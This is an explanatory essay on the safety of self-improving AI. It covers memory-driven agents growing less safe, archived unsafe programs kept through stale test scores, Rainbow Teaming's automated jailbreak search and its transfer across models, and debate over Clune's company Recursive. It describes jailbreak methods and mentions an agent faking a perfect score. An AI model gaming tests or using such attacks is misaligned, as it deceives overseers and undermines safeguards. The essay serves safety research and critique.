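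In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that store short lessons from past tasks and retrieve the most relevant ones for each new task. All the lessons came from harmless tasks, some on websites and others in a simulated household. The researchers then gave the agents harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of these requests that the agents carried out before and after they received a fixed collection of lessons.

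| Model | BrowserART (web) | Agent-SafetyBench (web) | SafeAgentBench (household) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
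| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

The rate rose in all 21 comparisons, by between 1.8 and 14 percentage points. Several increases are small, and many agents were far from safe to begin with, but a pattern this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance. When agents collected lessons as they worked, their safety fell early and did not recover. In runs of more than 800 steps, it declined further.

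Long instructions can distract a model, so Zhao and colleagues tested whether the length of the lessons was responsible by replacing them with extra description of the same length. GPT-4o's rate on BrowserART then stayed at 38 per cent, compared with 51 per cent when it had collected lessons, which showed that the content of the lessons was responsible. Retrieving more lessons at a time also made the agents less safe, although each lesson was harmless.

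The researchers then read the cases in which a lesson had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the lessons described how to do something. Some were general routines, while others, such as how to light something, were harmless in their original setting but dangerous elsewhere. None covered when to stop. In other cases, the lesson mainly helped the agent format its output correctly, so that it completed a task it had previously failed. These made up 38.9 per cent of the safe-to-unsafe cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the household test, but only 5 per cent for GPT-4o on BrowserART. Part of the measured decline in safety was therefore an increase in competence, and developers would need a different remedy for that part.

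Letting agents store examples of refusing harmful requests made them safer but less useful, because they also refused harmless requests. Hyperagents created a memory for themselves without being asked to, so a self-modifying system could acquire this weakness without a designer choosing it.

### When an old score keeps a bad program running

The Darwin Gödel Machine's lineage record lets people return to an earlier version if a later one turns out badly. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a system would use such an archive well by itself. They started with correct programs that controlled access to things such as files and tools, then had language models edit the programs repeatedly, often to make them more efficient.

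In one example, the original program checks a user's permission before every protected action. A more efficient version stores the result and checks again only when the user's access token changes. This version passes every test until the service introduces delegated permission, which someone else can withdraw without changing the token. If someone does, the program keeps acting for a user who no longer has permission.

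Zhang, Wang and colleagues introduced rules of this kind after four generations of editing. Of the 24 programs GPT-5.6 Sol had produced by then, 22 became unsafe, although they had passed every earlier test. The unedited originals all still worked correctly. Sheth and colleagues had argued that safety checks expire, and this experiment shows this happening when only a program's surroundings change.

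Another experiment used the Darwin Gödel Machine's own procedures for choosing parents and updating the archive. In 22 of 48 histories, the system kept selecting an unsafe program because it had scored well on the old tests, even though the archive already contained a correct program. When the researchers rescored the archives with current tests and let the search continue, all 48 histories ended with a correct program. Three programs still proved unsafe in tests that combined events in new ways, compared with 25 when the system relied on old scores.

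Detecting a failure did not always end it. In 14 cases, the program in use and both proposed replacements failed their tests. Such systems commonly keep the current program when nothing better is available, and under that rule all 14 unsafe programs stayed in use. Going back to the original program restored safety every time.

Which program the models edited next also mattered. The researchers took 42 programs that had become unsafe and had three language models try to repair them. After six generations of editing the failed programs, 14 were still unsafe. When the models edited the original program instead, only one unsafe program remained in use. The advantage varied a lot between models.

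These precautions still allowed the programs to improve. In the main study, two methods always ended with fully correct programs: testing every version in full, and returning to an earlier version that passed the current tests, or pausing if none did. Both cut the average resources needed to run the programs by more than 43 per cent, not counting those used for testing. A program that people use only briefly might not save enough to make up for its testing.

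Zhang, Wang and colleagues also separated the programs that could run from those that could serve as parents for further edits. When only the running program had to pass the current tests, unsafe programs served as parents in 46 of 432 cases, but none of them went into use. All 72 histories ended with a program that passed the original tests. When only the parents had to pass, 22 histories ended with an unsafe program in use. A search can therefore keep unsafe programs as parents without putting them into use, as long as the programs that run are checked.

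The original program usually still worked after the rules changed. In a separate test, a rule change made every earlier version invalid, and pausing kept the system safe until a language model produced a repair that passed. A search for something nobody has made before may likewise have no safe version to return to. The experiments also supplied new checks as soon as the rules changed, whereas a developer may not learn of a new danger until it has done harm.

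## Did the researchers follow their own advice?

Clune's 2019 paper gave programmers advice but hardly any safeguards to install. Clune called on the field to invest in safety research specific to AI-generating algorithms. He wanted people who build such algorithms to stay in constant contact with safety researchers, and ideally to do safety research themselves. He also wanted them to take precautions to keep the work safe and to align the values of any resulting AI with human values. He didn't specify how much money to invest, which precautions to take or who should check. Researchers can therefore easily follow this advice in part, and it would be hard to prove that any of them ignored it.

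He also asked whether people should ban research on searches that make simulated creatures suffer, and left the question open.

### Why publish a dangerous idea?

Clune thought it fair to ask why he was recruiting people to an approach he considered more dangerous than its rival. He believed that new technology does more good than harm, though he allowed that this one might be an exception. He also thought society could prepare better if it knew about the approach and its risks. If the approach was the fastest way to general AI, he found it hard to imagine that people would choose not to pursue it, because he struggled to think of a powerful technology that humanity had not invented soon after it was able to. He had argued at length with people who wanted him to keep quiet, and said he respected their opinions.

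The obvious objection is that publicity speeds up the danger. Besides warning people, Clune explained the three pillars, suggested how to reward a generator of environments, and argued for a substantial increase in investment. He could have warned the public by describing the risks without the research plan. In his defence, the plan drew largely on work that was already public. He held back some ideas for judging environments, but only because his group was still working on them.

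Clune's claim that general AI is inevitable is weaker than it looks. Technologies that people decided not to develop are easy to forget, so failing to think of any proves little. Human cloning may be one, since scientists announced the first monkeys cloned from body cells in 2018 but nobody is known to have cloned a person. Even if general AI is bound to arrive, the date isn't fixed. Clune wrote that people need to understand such a system around the time it becomes powerful, and a few more years would help with that.

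### Safety work from inside the field

Clune and two of his colleagues at Uber, Ecoffet and Lehman, soon wrote the 2020 paper on control and creativity, which is the most direct response to his call for safety research specific to open-ended systems. In *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019), Lehman had already shown how five kinds of accident studied in ordinary machine learning safety can each arise in evolutionary search.

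One of the five is specification gaming, which Lehman calls reward hacking. His real example came from Karl Sims, who evolved virtual creatures in the 1990s and rewarded them for moving forward. They evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over instead of learning to walk.

Lehman argued that his field's practices had hidden such problems. Researchers usually evolve robots in bare, enclosed simulations with nothing to break. When a reward produces something absurd, they correct the reward and publish only the version that worked. He suggested adding dangers to the standard tests, such as deep holes in the maze, and counting the disasters. Ecoffet and colleagues' test with walls is very similar.

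He also doubted that a search could explore safely without some human oversight. To learn what is dangerous, it would need an accurate model of the world that includes the possible catastrophes, labelled examples of everything that can go wrong, or experience under a supervisor who steps in. The first two require a great deal of human knowledge, and the third requires people's time.

Lehman's most fruitful suggestion was to use diverse search as a safety tool. Ordinary tests find the failures that testers think of, whereas a quality-diversity search can look for many different failures, including rare ones. Goldsby and Cheng had already used novelty search in 2010 to probe a robot's navigation system and a car's door locks. In their picture experiment of 2015, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had found a varied set of images that the image-recognition network confidently misidentified. Lehman thought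 that POET's obstacle courses could also be used to test finished walkers.

He left open whether the safety plans then popular in machine learning would apply to open-ended systems. One possible answer is Shah's later view that the problems would be harder but not fundamentally new.

### Rainbow Teaming

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, then attack them to find requests that still get through, a practice called red teaming. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) automates this with a version of MAP-Elites. Its grid crosses ten kinds of risk, such as criminal planning or self-harm, with ten styles of attack, such as role play or deliberate misspelling. The search tries to fill each of the 100 cells with a prompt that makes the chatbot give an unsafe answer.

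In each round, the program picks an existing attack at random and a different cell to aim for, favouring cells where the attacks are still weak. A language model rewrites the attack to fit the new risk and then the new style. The program throws away the result if it is too similar to the original, which happened about 24 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the chatbot answers the new attack. Another language model, the judge, compares this answer with the one that the cell's current attack produced, and the program keeps whichever attack produced the more unsafe answer.

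The judge compares answers instead of scoring them because a search can find answers that get higher scores than they deserve, as Bradley and colleagues suspected theirs had. Scores also have a maximum, and once an attack reaches it, the search can't identify a better one.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92 per cent of the attacks in the grid worked against small versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, and 98 per cent worked against two other small models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. An attack counted as working if GPT-4 classed the answer as unsafe. GPT-4 agreed with human raters 81 per cent of the time, nearly as often as the raters agreed with one another (83 per cent). The search did worse when it wrote every attack from scratch or varied attacks only within their own cells, so an attack designed for one purpose was often a useful starting point for an attack with another.

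These rates should be read cautiously, because an answer can be unsafe without being much use to a criminal. Samvelyan and colleagues also tried their method on a list of 100 specific harmful acts. They used two classifiers to judge 1,000 attacks. The stricter one, which came with the list, counted only eight as successful, covering seven of the acts. The other counted 66, covering 41 acts. A rival method that used the same model to write its attacks succeeded once by the stricter classifier and 14 times by the other, so Rainbow Teaming was still clearly better.

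Training on the attacks can also make a chatbot safer. Samvelyan and colleagues collected 1,500 attacks on the small Llama 2 model from 15 runs of the search. They trained the model to refuse the attacks from 12 runs and kept the other three runs for testing.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the attacks kept for testing | 92% | 0.3% |
| Success of the rival method on the specific harmful acts | 14% | 0% |
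| Success of a new Rainbow Teaming search | 92% | 39% |
| Score on school mathematics | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| Score on general knowledge | 41.2% | 40.5% |

The new search is the most informative test because it could adapt to the trained model. The attacks kept for testing came from searches against the untrained model, so they were very similar to those used in training. Even after training, the new search found working attacks for 39 per cent of the grid. Samvelyan and colleagues expected further rounds of attack and training to reduce this figure.

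They also used the method to look for other kinds of failure, and found trivia questions that a small model got wrong and a larger one got right, and prompts that led models to help with cyberattacks. An automatic judge counted all the cyberattack prompts as successes, while human experts accepted 80 to 94 per cent, depending on the model.

Rainbow Teaming deliberately collects attacks that selective discovery would forbid. This is acceptable as long as the attacks stay with the developers, but they also work on other models. On average, they were about half as successful against other models as against their original target. Those found with Llama 3 succeeded 66 per cent of the time against GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. Both developers and attackers can therefore use this method to test an expensive model at low cost.

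Samvelyan and colleagues presented the work at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and it later formed part of Samvelyan's thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025). The work carried out Lehman's suggestion well but only partly met Clune's request, because it used open-ended methods to test ordinary chatbots, whereas Clune had asked for research on the dangers of AI-generating algorithms. Developers of a self-modifying agent could run such a search on every new version. But somebody has to choose the grid's risk categories, and a version might become dangerous in a way that none of them covers.

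### How close was the contact?

The two fields had some contact from the start. In 2019, Clune thanked Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and David Krueger for discussions or comments. Brundage had written about responsible innovation in AI. Krueger later co-wrote the survey from which Hughes and colleagues took their five places for safeguards, and Clark co-wrote Anthropic's account of AI that builds itself. Shah's reviews in the Alignment Newsletter brought both early papers to the attention of safety researchers.

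Clune has also worked on AI risk more generally. In his 2026 essay, he mentions a 2024 article in *Science* that he wrote with Yoshua Bengio and others, which called on humanity to prioritise AI safety. He has advised officials or committees in the United States, Europe and Canada on AI risks, and has also advised non-profit organisations that work on safety.

This is a good record for one researcher, but it isn't quite the constant contact he recommended. Such contact would matter most before an experiment, when a safety researcher could still change its design. Acknowledgements and advice to governments don't show how often that happened.

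### Could the search itself cause suffering?

Clune knew that many readers would dismiss this concern as science fiction, and thought raising it was a risk to his career. He thought that if scientists could simulate a human brain and body down to every subatomic particle, the simulation would probably feel what the person feels. He therefore saw no good reason to rule out feelings in sufficiently complex artificial agents.

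AI-generating algorithms pose a particular problem because they may copy a process in which countless animals suffered before human intelligence appeared. Pain helps an animal avoid injury, so a search that rewards survival could unintentionally produce agents that feel something like pain. A search also tests and discards a great many agents. Clune compared the risk to a 1 per cent chance that an asteroid will end civilisation, which people would be foolish not to discuss.

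Clune asked whether it would be ethical to run such a search if suffering were necessary for general AI, or merely helpful. He also asked whether a ban could move effort towards designs that involve no suffering. A ban would need a test for suffering, and there is no agreed one. The maze robots, with about 33 connections each, are very unlikely to feel anything, but it is much harder to say which more complex agents might. Clune's main reason for publishing was also that the technology is inevitable because humanity always builds what it can, and if that is true, a ban will fail.

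In his 2026 essay, he writes about parents losing children to leukaemia and about people without clean water, but not about the agents that a search might create along the way.

### From research programme to company

In May 2026, Clune's company, Recursive Superintelligence, launched publicly with $650 million to build self-improving AI. The funding valued the company at $4.65 billion, according to *Recursive Superintelligence*, an article by GV, one of the lead investors. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* lists Tim Rocktäschel as another co-founder. He is an author of both the 2024 paper on superhuman AI and the Rainbow Teaming paper. Four of Clune's co-authors on the Darwin Gödel Machine also work at the company.

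Recursive describes its plan in terms similar to those used in 2019, with evolution as the model and open-ended algorithms as the fastest path to superintelligence. It intends to automate AI research first and other sciences later.

Clune published his essay, *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, in the same month. He wrote that he had lost sleep over the question and that he, too, fears self-improving AI. He gave three reasons for going ahead. He thinks the benefits will probably outweigh the risks, since superintelligence could cure all diseases and create abundance without further damage to nature. He believes humanity will build self-improving AI whatever he does, so careful people should be among those who build it. And he thinks open-ended methods can make AI safer, citing Rainbow Teaming as one example.

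In 2019 he used the second reason, inevitability, to argue for telling people about the danger, but by 2026 he was using it to argue for building the technology himself.

### What critics could reply

Critics have aimed some of their harshest words at companies larger than Recursive. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the statement *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) quotes a physics professor who called full autonomy in recursive self-improvement "the worst idea in the history of humanity". Both criticisms apply at least as well to Recursive, which exists to build recursively self-improving systems.

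Clune's judgement about benefits depends on some estimate of how self-improvement is likely to turn out. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that people don't even have clear frameworks for thinking about this. Clune gives no figures for either side of the comparison. He also compares superintelligence with the world as it is, although less autonomous AI might deliver many of the same cures. A mistaken delay could mean that many people die of diseases AI might have cured, but humanity could still go ahead later, whereas it might not get a second chance after a launch that went badly wrong.

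Conitzer also treats the decision to start as a game in which another party faces the same choice. A simplified example shows how much depends on the word "inevitable". Suppose that a careful company would cause a disaster with probability *a*, and a careless rival with probability *b*. If the careful company stays out, the rival goes ahead with probability *q*. If the careful company builds the system first, the rival does no further harm. Counting only the risk of disaster, the careful company makes the world safer by building if

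$$a < q\,b$$

If *a* is 10 per cent and *b* is 15 per cent, the careful company lowers the risk by entering only if *q* is more than two-thirds. Entering lowers the risk from 15 to 10 per cent if the rival is certain to go ahead, but raises it from 7.5 to 10 per cent if the rival has an even chance of doing so. The formula leaves out the possibility that a new competitor makes the rival hurry.

The case for a high *q* is much stronger than it was in 2019, because several companies are now pursuing self-improvement and none of them would stop if Clune did. But each of these companies can use the same argument, and together they create the race that each calls inevitable. The argument also works only if *a* is lower than *b*, meaning Recursive is more careful than the others.

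Clune's remaining reason has some merit, because open-ended search does find weaknesses that people miss. But Samvelyan and colleagues did that work at Meta and two universities, so it doesn't require a company that builds self-improving superintelligence.

### What Recursive has published about safety

The company's public commitments are general. Recursive wrote on its home page in May that it would "prioritize safety" throughout. Clune wrote in his essay that the company would increase its safety efforts "as needed" as the technology became more powerful. Neither text explains what would count as a need, when the company would pause, or whether outsiders could inspect its work. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson, who directs AI security research at the Institute for Security and Technology, asks which kinds of self-improvement call for stronger safeguards. Recursive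 would have to answer that question before anyone could hold it to its promise.

Its technical work has moved faster. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), published in June, describes a system that proposes an idea, tests it and uses the result to choose the next experiment. The system set records on three tests, two for training small language models quickly or cheaply and one for making code run faster on graphics chips. According to Machine Heart's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step*, it includes a check for reward hacking. This is a concrete measure, and a useful one, since an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments faked its way to a perfect score. But the check protects the results more than it protects people, because an agent can score well without cheating and still be dangerous.

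In July, Recursive signed a $410 million agreement with Amazon's cloud business for computing power. The announcement on Amazon's press site describes Recursive's AI as running experiments on "how to safely improve itself", so the system is supposed to work out safety as well.

Recursive released its first model, Flint, in October. *Introducing Flint* describes a programming model small enough to run on a laptop, built in under four months by people and AI agents. The automated research system helped with nearly every part, from the training data to the code that runs the model. Constantin (2026), in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, reports that Recursive published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. Outsiders can examine Flint closely, but Recursive can't take it back. The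 danger is probably slight for a small programming model. The research system that helped build Flint is more important to inspect, and publishing Flint's weights doesn't give outsiders access to it.
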